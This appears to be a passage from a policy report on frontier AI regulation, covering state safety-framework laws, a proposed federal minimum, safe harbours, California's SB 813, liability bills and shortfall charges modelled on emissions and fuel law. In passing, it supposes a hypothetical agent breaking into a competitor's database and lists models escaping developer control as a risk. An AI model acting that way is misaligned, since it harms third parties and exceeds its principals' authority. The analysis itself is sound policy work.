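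The penalties may also be too small to matter. A million dollars is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that qualifies as a large developer, and a far smaller share of the biggest companies' revenue. Fines for several violations could add up, and bad publicity might cost more than the fines. Even so, a company deciding whether to delay a valuable product would have little financial reason to wait.

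### A federal minimum

In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, proposed that Congress appoint a federal regulator to set minimum standards that every safety framework must meet. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* accepts that state laws on safety frameworks were necessary, but objects that the laws do not guarantee an adequate framework. The proposal covers developers that train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training.

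Each framework would have to address five kinds of risk: biological, nuclear and similar weapons, offensive cyber capability, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each risk, the developer would explain how it tests the model, why those tests are sufficient, and which results would make it act. The regulator would periodically revise the minimum requirements, using developers' published commitments, government technical analysis, independent research and its own examiners' findings. If one developer demonstrated a stronger safeguard, the regulator could require it of all developers in the next revision.

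ARI distinguishes compliance assurance, which establishes whether a developer follows its framework, from adequacy assurance, which establishes whether the framework itself meets the federal minimum. The Illinois auditors will do roughly the first. Accredited private firms could eventually take over much of the compliance work, but the government would always decide on adequacy. ARI thinks no healthy market of private verifiers exists today, so the government would have to do all the checking at first, with its own funding and special hiring powers. This view is less optimistic than the one behind the Illinois law, which relies on private auditors from 2028.

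A federal minimum would stop the second company in the earlier example from promising only to consider its results. Whether the regulator would need the missing method to apply that minimum depends on what "adequate" means. If "adequate" means "at least as careful as the best current practice", the regulator can manage without the method. Suppose three developers give outside biologists thirty days with each model and a fourth gives them five. The regulator can require thirty days from all four without knowing whether thirty days is enough, because three have shown that it is feasible.

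But ARI also says that "proven feasibility informs the floor but does not cap it", so the regulator could demand measures that no developer has yet demonstrated. To justify a particular level, the regulator would need to know how much safety the extra measures add, and nobody has a method for working that out. ARI's rule that the minimum can never fall raises the same problem. The regulator may relax a technical requirement if the science improves, but only if the public's margin of safety does not shrink, so it would have to measure that margin before replacing an old safeguard with a better one. Without that measurement, a cautious regulator might keep a useless test for years because it could not show that dropping it was harmless.

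Developers may also stop volunteering their best ideas. If this year's published commitment may become next year's legal minimum, a developer has a reason to commit to less. The leading company might not mind, since a higher minimum would burden its competitors too, but a company struggling to keep up would mind.

The proposal is better than letting developers decide for themselves what is adequate. It would raise the worst frameworks towards the best and make someone responsible for judging whether tests are any good. But for now it would establish only that developers are as careful as their peers, and the whole industry's practice could be inadequate. ARI seems aware of this. Its blueprint includes an emergency power to halt a release and, unlike proposals such as California's SB 813, gives developers no safe harbour for passing an examination.

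### How outcome duties soften

Outcome duties, which someone who finds process duties too weak might prefer, may differ less from process duties in practice than on paper. Reed and colleagues found reason to think this when they studied European data protection law and British financial regulation, both of which require firms to achieve stated outcomes.

Regulators have enforced outcome duties against organisations that blamed their software. The Dutch tax authority used an automated system that wrongly flagged thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. It argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority rejected that argument. An outcome duty therefore seems to avoid the problem of having no accepted method, since the firm either achieved the outcome or did not.

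Reed and colleagues argue that such duties soften in two steps. First, the regulator publishes guidance on how to comply, and its enforcement policy states or implies that a firm that fails despite following the guidance will only have to correct the failure for the future. Second, firms comply mainly by setting up systems to manage risk, and because no such system can prevent every failure, the regulator finds it hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated one. The duty then becomes one of "due diligence", which they place above reasonable care and skill but well below an absolute obligation.

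If this is right, a strict outcome duty for frontier models would probably become much like a process duty. A regulator would issue guidance on testing, developers would follow it, and a developer whose model failed anyway would cite the guidance. Legislators might then do better to state the process duty explicitly, so that they can debate its content and the public can see how much protection it gives.

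The argument is limited because it rests on a reading of laws, guidance and enforcement policies, with no count of how often firms that followed guidance escaped penalties. Microsoft helped to fund the research, though the researchers take responsibility for the views in it. The argument also concerns ordinary failures in industries with many firms and many small breaches. Reed and colleagues quote a policy in which the British data protection regulator reserves the right to use its strongest powers immediately in serious or high-risk cases, and a catastrophe involving a frontier model would surely be one.

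A softened outcome duty also has advantages over a process duty. The firm has to demonstrate compliance, at least under data protection law, and the regulator can tighten its guidance without new legislation. Under SB 53, by contrast, the Attorney General has to show that a developer broke its own plan or one of the disclosure rules. Reed and colleagues also warn that compliance with process duties tends to become a box-ticking exercise when a law specifies procedures in detail, as the AI Act does.

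### The federal proposals

Congress has not yet decided which of these approaches, if any, should apply nationally. ARI reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation and that Congress is considering many measures of its own. The proposals include the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act. According to CSIS, the White House asked in March 2026 for a light national framework that would override state AI laws. Its June 2026 executive order created only a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to models before release.

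The state laws already allow federal rules to replace some of their requirements. California and New York can let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule. The Senate's version of the Illinois bill would accept compliance with federal law more broadly, but only if that law requires equivalent independent audits. ARI's blueprint takes a similar approach at the federal level. Complying with federal law would satisfy a state requirement only where the federal duty covers the same conduct and protects people at least as well. A federal law that overrode the states entirely would be simpler for developers, but if it left out audits, it would end Illinois's experiment with audits before the first auditor had reported.

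## The case for protecting developers who follow recognised practice

The fines in the American state laws are small, but a company whose model hurts someone can also face a lawsuit, and damages can far exceed a million dollars. A jury may then have to decide whether the company was careful enough, often years after it released the model. Supporters of safe harbours think developers should be able to find out beforehand whether their precautions are enough. They want the state, or a body it trusts, to recognise good practice and protect the companies that follow it.

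Suppose a developer releases a model in March after running every safety test its competitors run. In November, a criminal gets past the safeguards with a trick no tester had tried, and uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital sues. By the time of the trial, the trick is well known, and a filter that blocks it costs almost nothing. The jurors are supposed to consider what the developer could have foreseen in March, but they may find it hard to believe that a careful company missed something so simple.

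Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argues in an exchange with readers of his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that society should not "entrust decisions on these highly technical matters to random judges and juries". He would limit or abolish most injury claims against developers of foundation models, and let contracts settle more of the disputes over who pays. As a compromise, he suggests that companies or a standards body define best practice for security and risk, and that any company meeting it get an effective safe harbour. Ball thinks businesses and their insurers mostly need answers about everyday losses, which people debating catastrophes ignore.

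Fear of lawsuits could also make AI products less useful. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, an article from the free-speech group FIRE, cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. FIRE argues that broad liability for chatbot advice would push developers to block practical answers, such as which chemicals to use on a bathroom, because those answers can lead to injury. The article draws on an American appeal court's refusal to hold a publisher liable after two foragers trusted its mushroom encyclopaedia and needed liver transplants. FIRE's argument is about free speech, but a safe harbour would also ease developers' fear of lawsuits.

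The Institute for Law & AI told a group of US senators that AI may make existing liability law inconsistent and uncertain, and that the law may penalise the wrong people as a result. But it also called liability a critical tool and warned that victims might go uncompensated. The uncertainty is therefore a reason to clarify the law, though not necessarily in developers' favour.

### What courts do without a safe harbour

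The hospital could sue without a special AI law, because tort law, which covers compensation for injuries, already requires everyone to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains how American courts would probably apply it to frontier developers. In an ordinary negligence case, the hospital would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage.

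Recognised practice already counts in such a case, but mostly against the developer. Courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, and often treat the breach of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence. But unless a legislature has decided otherwise, they typically regard compliance with regulations as "necessary, but not sufficient" to avoid liability. A developer that ran all the usual tests can still lose if the jury thinks the whole industry tests too little. One of Ball's readers says American carmakers follow international software safety standards such as ISO 26262, with outside assessment, and complain that people still sue them in the US.

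Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Traditional examples include storing explosives in populated areas and keeping wild animals. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought courts could conceivably apply strict liability to frontier AI, but noted that they rarely extend it to new activities. Product liability, which is partly strict, was another possibility, although in 2024 the most common view seemed to be that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical one. That view may be changing. In Garcia v. Character.AI, a case about a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a child's suicide, the court allowed a product liability claim to proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.

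Courts could also disagree about liability for misuse. A manufacturer usually isn't liable for a criminal act that nobody could have foreseen, and some courts have protected gun makers even from claims over foreseeable misuse. Each of the 50 states has its own tort law, so the hospital might win in one state and lose in another.

Under the negligence standard, a careful developer already has a good defence to the hospital's claim. Supporters of a safe harbour want it to also protect a careful developer that a jury would have wrongly blamed. But it could protect a careless developer that has the right certificate too. Suppose the developer had the model certified in January, but staff discovered the trick in February and managers released the model anyway. A jury that heard this would probably find for the hospital, but a safe harbour based only on the certificate would defeat the claim. The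 case for a safe harbour depends heavily on which situation would be more common, and courts have decided too few cases about general-purpose models for anyone to know.

### Five choices in designing a safe harbour

A legislature first has to choose what a developer must do to earn the protection, such as passing a test, following a management standard, publishing information or undergoing an audit. A developer can complete an audit that finds serious problems, so the law has to specify whether completing the audit is enough or the developer also needs a good result.

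Someone then has to confirm that the developer qualifies, which could be a government agency, a private certifier or a court. The legislature could also let developers declare their own compliance, which is the cheapest option and the easiest to abuse. Private certifiers can probably hire specialists faster than an agency can, but they may depend on fees from the companies they assess.

The strength of the protection matters most to the hospital. In the weakest form, compliance is evidence of care, and the jury weighs it against the other evidence. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that the developer was careful unless the hospital proves otherwise. (European authorities must make a similar assumption about a product that follows a harmonised standard.) The developer has to prove an affirmative defence, but that defence can succeed even if the developer was careless in some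 other way. Immunity is stronger still, because it can end the case before the hospital has seen any of the developer's internal documents.

Exclusions determine which conduct or harm can still lead to a lawsuit. If the law excludes only intentional misconduct, the managers who ignored the February warning keep their protection, since they did not mean to hurt anyone. Excluding recklessness as well would probably allow them to be sued.

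Finally, the protection has to end at some point. A legislature can set an expiry date, but it also has to decide which date counts in a lawsuit. Suppose a developer releases a model in 2027 after a recognised test, researchers discredit the test in 2028, and the model causes an injury in 2030. The developer is still protected if courts judge the test by its standing at release. If they judge it by its standing at the time of the injury, the developer has to keep retesting its old models to stay protected.

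Two American bills have proposed different conditions for protecting developers. California's SB 813 began as a plan to protect developers that obtained a private certificate. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in 2025, would protect developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their models, provided the developers are open about those models. Her office argued that current rules expose developers to "unbounded legal risk even when trained professionals are using these tools", NBC News reported. The bill relies on the professional to catch the model's mistakes, and it does little for people outside professional settings. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, instead proposes a safe harbour for the people who examine a developer.

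The table runs from the weakest protection to the strongest.

| Source of protection | What earns it | Who confirms it | Strength | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tort law | Following industry standards and safety rules | The jury, case by case | Evidence of care | Jury may find the standards themselves inadequate |
| SB 813 as signed in 2026 | An audit that follows a standard identified under the law | An auditor | Evidence, "not conclusive" | None specific |
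| EU harmonised standards | Following the standard | The company or an outside assessor, depending on the product | Rebuttable presumption of compliance with the AI Act | Only the requirements that the standard covers |
| SB 813 in spring 2025 | Certification of a model or application | Private bodies designated by the Attorney General | Affirmative defence in injury and property suits | No protection for intentional misconduct; certifiers can withdraw a certificate |
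| RISE Act (proposed) | Openness about the model | No outside certifier | Immunity | Professional use only; no protection for reckless or wilful misconduct |

### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025. In the version the law firm Pillsbury described that spring, private organisations would apply to the state's Attorney General for renewable three-year terms as certifiers. Each applicant would need a plan for dealing with serious risks, including cyberattacks, biological and nuclear weapons, and models that escape their developer's control. The certifiers would audit developers and withdraw certificates from systems that no longer complied. A certified developer would have an affirmative defence in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage, unless it caused the harm through intentional misconduct.

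The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 10 votes to 0 in April 2025, but the Appropriations Committee held it back in May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. McNerney put forward a new version in January 2026. Under this version, a state commission would designate the certifiers, renamed "independent verification organizations", which would still certify models.

The bill probably no longer included the affirmative defence by then. The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis for senators, *SB 813* (2026), lists no protection in court among the bill's provisions. Its section on costs mentions a rebuttable presumption, but that section also uses the old name for the certifiers, so it was probably left over from an earlier draft.

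The bill was opposed by groups that seldom agree, including the California Chamber of Commerce, the technology association TechNet, the Consumer Attorneys of California and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Lawyers who represent injured people had an obvious reason to dislike a legal shield. TechNet had almost the opposite complaint, that the bill "lacks clear incentives". This makes sense if the shield had already been removed from the bill, because developers would then have had to let a certifier examine them for little in return.

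The Senate passed the January version by 31 votes to 7. Assembly amendments then removed the commission and the certification of models. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August 2026, and the Senate accepted the changes with no votes against. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September.

The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) is mainly about auditors. California's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating independent verification organisations by January 2028. Applicants must show that they are competent and independent, and describe the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. Developers do not have to hire these organisations, which may charge the companies they assess as long as the payment does not depend on the findings.

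Almost none of the original protection survives. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an auditor's use of a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A jury can therefore consider the audit and still find the developer negligent, much as it already can with any industry standard. The law also says that failing to meet one of its standards does not create liability by itself. This gives developers some reassurance, but a jury can still treat the failure as evidence of carelessness under ordinary tort law.

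The law may still help a future legislature design a safe harbour. Designated organisations must summarise their standards and methods in annual reports, and the agency must bring together safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes the framework as voluntary and flexible. After a few years, California might know which kinds of audit find real problems and could then decide whether any deserve legal protection, whereas the original bill would have promised that protection at the start.

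### Protecting a practice that nobody has shown to work

A safe harbour makes most sense when following the practice makes people safer. If passing a crash test protects a carmaker from certain lawsuits, an injured driver may lose a claim, but drivers as a group get safer cars. With frontier models, nobody can yet promise that safety gain. If Stanovsky and colleagues are right about how little benchmark scores reveal, a certificate based on them could take away the hospital's claim without making the attack any less likely.

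Suppose certifiers require a model to refuse 2,000 known attack prompts. Three years later, researchers find that new attacks succeed against certified models as often as against uncertified ones. The certifiers can correct the test for future models, but every hospital that lost its claim against a certified developer in the meantime has had to bear its own losses.

One of Ball's critics on Hyperdimensional asked why the law should treat compliance as conclusive "without foreknowledge of what the actual standards are". Companies can already tell a jury that they followed industry standards, and the critic thought juries should remain free to disagree, because the companies that write the standards have a financial interest in them. The critic also expected market pressure to push the standards towards a rubber stamp, but was much more open to Ball's alternative of a body with public and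 private members.

The 2025 version of SB 813 tried to address this concern by requiring certifiers to be independent of industry. But several organisations could have applied to be certifiers, and a developer might have chosen the most lenient. The Attorney General could have refused to renew a lax certifier's term, but identifying one would have required some idea of what adequate testing looks like.

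Supporters can reply that juries have no accepted method either. If experts can't say whether a model was safe enough, twelve members of the public are unlikely to do better, and they will be guessing after the harm has happened. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks courts will reliably identify careless developers. But a jury has some information that a certifier lacks, since it can examine how the model failed and what the developer knew at the time. A jury's mistake also affects only one case, whereas a mistaken safe harbour affects every case until someone corrects it. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that tort law can adapt faster than regulation, because courts consider each case on its own facts. They accept that it can be slow too, since a single case may last for years and most claims settle before judgment.

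Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813, compared the plan to accounting standards, the cybersecurity frameworks of the US standards agency NIST, and the LEED scheme for environmentally friendly buildings. These examples show that experts outside government can write standards that companies use. They are less useful for deciding whether a standard can justify taking away an injured person's claim. An accountant can check a company's profits against its records, and an inspector can check whether a building has the promised insulation, but a certifier of frontier models would have to judge whether a safeguard will stop attacks that nobody has invented yet.

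### Narrower safe harbours

Shorter protection would reduce some of these problems. The early version of SB 813 gave certifiers three-year terms, which is a long time when new models appear every few months. A legislature could make each certificate last a year, or end it whenever the developer substantially changes the model. It could also let the agency suspend a test as soon as someone shows that it does not work. These measures would limit the number of people who lose their claims because of a bad test, but they would also give developers less of the certainty they want. A company planning a five-year investment would still not know what the law will protect in the third year.

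Another option is to protect developers who follow recognised practice from penalties but still allow negligence claims against them for damages. A fine is a punishment, and it seems unfair to punish a company for missing a standard that nobody could have described to it. Damages also determine who bears a loss that has already occurred. If the developer doesn't pay for the hospital's ruined computers, the hospital usually will, although it had no control over the model's safeguards. This option therefore fits the fairness argument better than a full shield does, but it doesn't address Ball's main objection, which is to lawsuits.

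A legislature could also exclude the worst harms, such as mass deaths or attacks on essential services, from the protection. Test results are least informative about these events, so a certificate is weakest as evidence in such cases. Ball might accept a version of this exclusion, because he concedes that contracts cannot deal with the catastrophes that worry safety researchers. But he warns that lawyers would stretch any definition of "critical harms" until it covered ordinary accidents.

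The exclusion would add less deterrence than it appears to. A company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages gives it little extra reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it many times over. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that regulation has to deal with harms of that size. For a hospital with a £5 million loss, by contrast, an ordinary lawsuit can work reasonably well, and a safe harbour would take that option away.

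### Making developers easier to sue

Some legislators want to move the law in the opposite direction. On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). In her press release, carried by Targeted News Service, she presents it as a way to hold developers accountable for harm caused by their agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as sending messages or running code). On the same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for "catastrophic" AI risks (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

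Ball's preferred system of contracts is hardest to apply to third parties. Suppose a small firm tells an agent to find new customers, and the agent breaks into a competitor's database to get their names. Unlike the firm, the competitor never agreed to the developer's terms of service, and it had no chance to negotiate a price for the risk or to make the agent safer. If the small firm has no money, the competitor can recover its losses only from the developer. Ball's critic argued on similar grounds that a negligent developer should pay, since it could have prevented the harm far more easily than the victim. Ball answered that contracts can deal with some harm to third parties, and he doubted that harm to complete bystanders was common enough to dominate the debate.

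The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes a broader draft law, the Great American AI Act. The Act would apply leading state rules on safety plans, incident reports and outside audits nationwide, and enforce them with civil penalties. A civil penalty punishes the developer but, unlike a successful lawsuit, doesn't compensate the competitor in the example.

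Other proposals also widen liability, in different ways:

- The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* names Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley as its authors.
- Hawley's newer bill with Senator Chris Murphy deals with hacking. It would make developers liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place, as MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports.
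- New Jersey's A5607 would make chatbot providers pay for injuries to users even if they took all reasonable care, according to National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*.
- A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would prevent companies from arguing that a model "acted on its own". It would also cancel contracts that pass a frontier developer's liability on to other businesses.

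The New Jersey bill does not depend on an accepted testing method, because a court would ask whether the chatbot injured the user, not whether the provider's tests were good enough. An editorial in DT Next's *Product liability* defends strict liability by comparing AI to a tiger, whose owner pays for a bite however well he trained or guarded the animal. It also cites law professor Bryan Choi, who notes that lawmakers imposed strict liability on early aviation. Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, a court would have to decide which safeguards were "reasonable", so it would face the same technical dispute as a court in a negligence case.

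Strict liability also has problems. The injured person still has to connect the harm to a particular model, and someone whose bank password was stolen may never learn that the thief used AI. Strict liability would also strengthen FIRE's objection, because a provider that pays for every injury has more reason to refuse to answer useful questions. But FIRE accepts that free-speech law may treat an agent that takes action differently from a chatbot that gives information. A law about agents that break into databases would probably restrict far fewer useful answers than one about chatbots that give bad advice on mushrooms.

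## The case for demanding more than present methods give and charging for the shortfall

A legislature can set a safety duty that no present method can meet and charge each developer for the part it misses. A developer that pays can stay on the market, but it has a reason to look for a method that meets the duty, because finding one would end the payments. This pressure is more direct than that of liability, which puts pressure on a developer only if it expects someone to suffer harm, trace the harm to its model and win in court.

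Supporters of technology-forcing law believe that firms rarely invest in methods the law doesn't require, and American carmakers gave them some evidence. In the late 1960s, federal limits on exhaust fumes had to be feasible with existing technology, so an industry that invented nothing faced no stricter limit. A cabinet secretary complained to Congress in 1967 that the state of the art "has tended to meander along" until regulation pulled it forward (Judge Leventhal, 1973, in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*). In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay emission controls, and the parties later settled.

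Supporters prefer a charge to a plain ban because firms may doubt that a ban would be enforced. In theory, the American environmental regulator, EPA, could have shut down the car industry if its 1975 models failed the new limits. But Leventhal wrote that this power "would undoubtedly never be exercised", since about one in seven American jobs depended on cars. A company that expects the government to back down has little reason to hurry. It would probably take a charge of a few thousand dollars per car more seriously, because a regulator can collect that without closing a factory.

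None of the AI laws and bills described so far contains a shortfall charge. The fines in California, New York and Illinois punish a developer for breaking the rules, and paying one doesn't give the developer permission to carry on. ARI's blueprint partly resembles the proposal, since its regulator could require safeguards that no developer has yet demonstrated. But the regulator's emergency power is to halt a release, not to charge for a shortfall. The working examples of such charges come from American environmental and energy law.

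### A one-year suspension for carmakers

In December 1970, Congress ordered carmakers to cut two pollutants, hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, by at least 90% from their 1970 levels by the 1975 model year. EPA translated this into limits of 0.41 and 3.4 grams per mile, and a car had to stay within them for 50,000 miles. Nobody was selling a car that could do this. Congress therefore allowed EPA to suspend the limits, but only for a year, and only if it found that:

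- the suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare;
- the applicant had made "all good faith efforts" to comply;
- the applicant had shown that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough;
- a study by the National Academy of Sciences, and other information, did not indicate that the technology was available.

Five manufacturers applied for a suspension in the spring of 1972, and EPA had 60 days to decide. Of the 500 test cars it had data on, only one had met both limits, and none had been driven 50,000 miles. EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, refused the suspension anyway because he predicted the companies could meet the limits in time.

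He predicted a car's emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a deterioration factor. For Ford he used factors of about 0.8, which meant that the cars would get cleaner with age. The Academy had used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.4 grams of hydrocarbons at 4,000 miles would emit 0.32 grams at 50,000 using his factor, and pass, but 1 gram using the Academy's, more than twice the limit. General Motors had not tested the type of catalyst EPA preferred, so EPA calculated how a General Motors engine might perform with a catalyst tested mainly on Fords.

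Four of the companies appealed, and the court sent the decision back to EPA in February 1973. Judge Leventhal accepted that EPA could consider technology that didn't exist yet, as long as it made a prediction rather than a prophecy. The companies had to produce their test results, and they had. Once those results showed failure, EPA had to justify its own forecast as reliable, and the court found that it hadn't. The judges did not order a suspension, because EPA had made no findings on good faith or the public interest.

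The court also disagreed with EPA about which mistake would be worse. George Allen, an EPA official, had argued that the agency could correct a wrongful refusal to suspend the limits by relaxing them later, but could hardly withdraw a suspension that companies had relied on. Leventhal answered that relaxing the limits late would hurt the most advanced company. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors, and cleaner cars at the time cost more and drove worse. If Ford prepared to build them and EPA then loosened the limits because General Motors couldn't comply, Ford would have spent money making its cars less attractive. The Academy thought a one-year delay would add little pollution, so the court considered a wrongful refusal the greater risk.

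Ruckelshaus granted the suspension that April, but with conditions. The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) reproduces his reasons. He feared that fitting catalysts to every model at once would cause parts shortages and production stoppages. He therefore set interim limits of 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, about half what the 1974 rules allowed. In California, which bought about a tenth of new American cars, he set limits of 0.9 and 9 grams, which he expected to force manufacturers to use catalysts there. The companies therefore had to spend their extra year learning to mass-produce catalysts.

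A similar suspension for AI would depend heavily on the good-faith condition. A developer could easily show that no accepted method was available, since nobody has one. To refuse a suspension, a regulator would need a reliable forecast of when a method would arrive, which is probably harder than forecasting how a known catalyst will age. It could more easily examine what the developer had spent on the search, whom it had hired and whether it had shared data with outside researchers. This would still take some judgement, since a company can run a research programme without being committed to its success.

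### Charges per engine and per megawatt-hour

The applicant paid nothing for the suspension and only had to meet the interim limits. Congress tried a different approach for heavy-duty engines, such as those in lorries, when it amended the Clean Air Act in 1977. Section 206(g) lets a manufacturer sell an engine that misses an emission limit if the manufacturer pays a nonconformance penalty based on how far the engine exceeds the limit.

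EPA must also raise the penalties periodically, to encourage manufacturers to develop engines that comply. The penalties must remove any competitive disadvantage to manufacturers whose engines already comply. If meeting the limit adds $2,000 to the cost of an engine, a manufacturer that misses it could undercut its rivals by that amount, so the penalty must be at least $2,000. The company that complies first then no longer loses sales to one that doesn't, which was the problem that worried the court in Ford's case.

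The Act also limits how far an engine can miss the standard. EPA sets an upper limit on emissions, and a manufacturer can't sell an engine that exceeds that limit, even if it pays the charge for missing the standard.

Many American states apply a simpler charge to electricity suppliers. They require each supplier to get a set share of its power from renewable sources and to prove it with certificates, usually one for each megawatt-hour. A supplier without enough certificates makes an alternative compliance payment for each one it lacks. If the payment is $50, a supplier that is 1,000 certificates short owes $50,000. It has no reason to pay more than $50 for a certificate, so the payment also caps the market price. Some states, including Massachusetts, spend the money on renewable energy, so suppliers that miss the requirement still help fund it.

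### Pricing a missing gallon of fuel

The federal Renewable Fuel Standard uses a more complicated formula. Since 2006 it has required refiners and importers to add renewable fuel to the country's supply. In 2007 Congress set targets for one category, cellulosic biofuel, which is made from the woody and fibrous parts of plants. The targets rose to 16 billion gallons in 2022. They depended on a great deal of innovation, and Judge Pillard (2024), in *Sinclair Wyoming Refining Company LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency*, concludes that Congress "dramatically overestimated" how fast production could grow.

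Each year EPA converts the national target into a percentage of the gasoline and diesel that each company produces or imports. In 2023 the percentage for cellulosic fuel was 0.48%, so a refiner that made a billion gallons of gasoline and diesel owed 4.8 million gallons of cellulosic fuel. Cellulosic fuel producers receive a tradable credit for roughly every gallon, and a refiner complies by buying credits and handing them in, so it doesn't have to make the fuel itself.

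If EPA projects that cellulosic biofuel production will fall short of the target, it must cut the target to the amount it expects to be available and offer waiver credits for sale. A refiner can use these in place of fuel credits. eCFR's *What are the provisions for cellulosic biofuel waiver credits?* sets the price at the greater of $0.25 or $3.00 minus the wholesale price of gasoline. EPA adjusts the $0.25 and the $3.00 for inflation.

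EPA's *Cellulosic Waiver Credit Price Calculation for 2025* (2026) adjusts both amounts for inflation. Consumer prices rose by a factor of 1.488 between January 2009 and June 2024, so the $0.25 became $0.37 and the $3.00 became $4.46. Gasoline averaged $2.56 a gallon over the year to June 2024. Subtracting that from $4.46 gives $1.90, or $1.91 with EPA's unrounded figures. Because $1.91 is more than $0.37, it was the price of a waiver credit for 2025.

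The charge falls as gasoline gets more expensive. At $3.50 a gallon it would have been $0.96, and above about $4.09 it would have stayed at the $0.37 minimum. The formula makes sense if the aim is to keep cellulosic fuel competitive. Until the minimum applies, a gallon of gasoline plus a waiver credit costs about $4.46, so a producer that can supply cellulosic fuel for less has a chance of finding a buyer, whatever the oil price.

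The regulation also makes waiver credits less useful than credits for actual cellulosic fuel. A refiner can't resell them, get a refund, save them for another year or use them to cover an earlier deficit. It also has to buy a second fuel credit, because cellulosic fuel counts towards a wider target for "advanced" biofuels and a waiver credit does not. The second credit averaged $0.78 in 2024, according to EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2025). At that price, using a waiver credit for 2025 would cost $2.69 a gallon in total.

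Waiver credits, however, charge each refiner only for failing to buy the fuel that does exist. Nobody pays for the industry's joint failure to meet the target that Congress set, because EPA first reduces the target to what producers can supply. For 2022 it cut the requirement from 16 billion gallons to 0.63 billion, which removed about 96% of the original duty. Refiners could then buy waiver credits to meet their share of the remaining 4%. Charging them for the other 15.37 billion gallons at the 2025 price would have come to about $29 billion.

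### How large the charge has to be

Invented numbers make the difference between a free waiver and a charge easier to see. Suppose a law requires AI developers to show by 2030 that their models meet a safety limit, and nobody yet knows how. One developer could run a $60 million research programme with a 50% chance of finding the method. If the programme succeeds, the developer avoids the charge.

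On average, the programme saves the developer half the charge, so spending $60 million on it is worthwhile only if the charge exceeds $120 million. With a charge of $200 million, the average saving is $100 million, which is $40 million more than the research costs. With a charge of $100 million, the average saving is only $50 million, and a developer that cares only about money will pay the charge and do no research. The charge can be spread over several years, because the developer would also count the payments it expects to avoid in later years.

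More generally, the charge has to exceed the cost of the research divided by its chance of success. If the chance is 10%, the charge has to exceed $600 million. A legislature is unlikely to know the chance, and developers have a reason to understate it. If Stanovsky and colleagues are right that current deep learning rules out advance assurance, the chance is zero, so no charge would produce the method and the payments would just be a tax on releasing models.

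A free waiver that applies whenever nobody has the method removes the reward for finding it. Suppose two developers each face a $200 million charge, and each can run the same programme with an independent 50% chance of finding the method. Under the free waiver, neither pays while both lack the method. Once either finds it, the waiver ends and a developer without the method owes the full charge. The table shows one developer's average total cost in millions of dollars.

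| Rule | Developer's choice | If its rival does no research | If its rival does research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge always applies | Does research | 160 | 160 |
| Charge always applies | Does none | 200 | 200 |
| Free waiver while nobody has the method | Does research | 60 | 110 |
| Free waiver while nobody has the method | Does none | 0 | 100 |

Whatever the rival does, research is cheaper than doing nothing when the charge always applies, and doing nothing is cheaper under the free waiver. The $110 million in the table is the $60 million programme plus an average of $50 million from the one-in-four chance of failing while the rival succeeds.

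A much larger charge would help only partly. If the charge is above $240 million, a developer that expects its rival to do research is better off doing some too, since it might otherwise be the only one paying. But if it expects its rival to do none, it can still save $60 million by also doing none. Two developers that trust each other to do no research pay nothing. A limit that depends on what the industry has achieved therefore rewards companies for failing together, which is why the Justice Department's allegation against the carmakers is relevant here.

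A good-faith condition would change the result if the regulator could enforce it, because a developer that did no research would owe the charge even if everyone else had failed. The charge could also give outsiders a reason to develop methods. Refiners only have to buy cellulosic fuel, not invent it, and a developer facing a $200 million charge might similarly pay a university or testing company almost that much for a method the regulator would accept.

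### What happened when no credits were on sale

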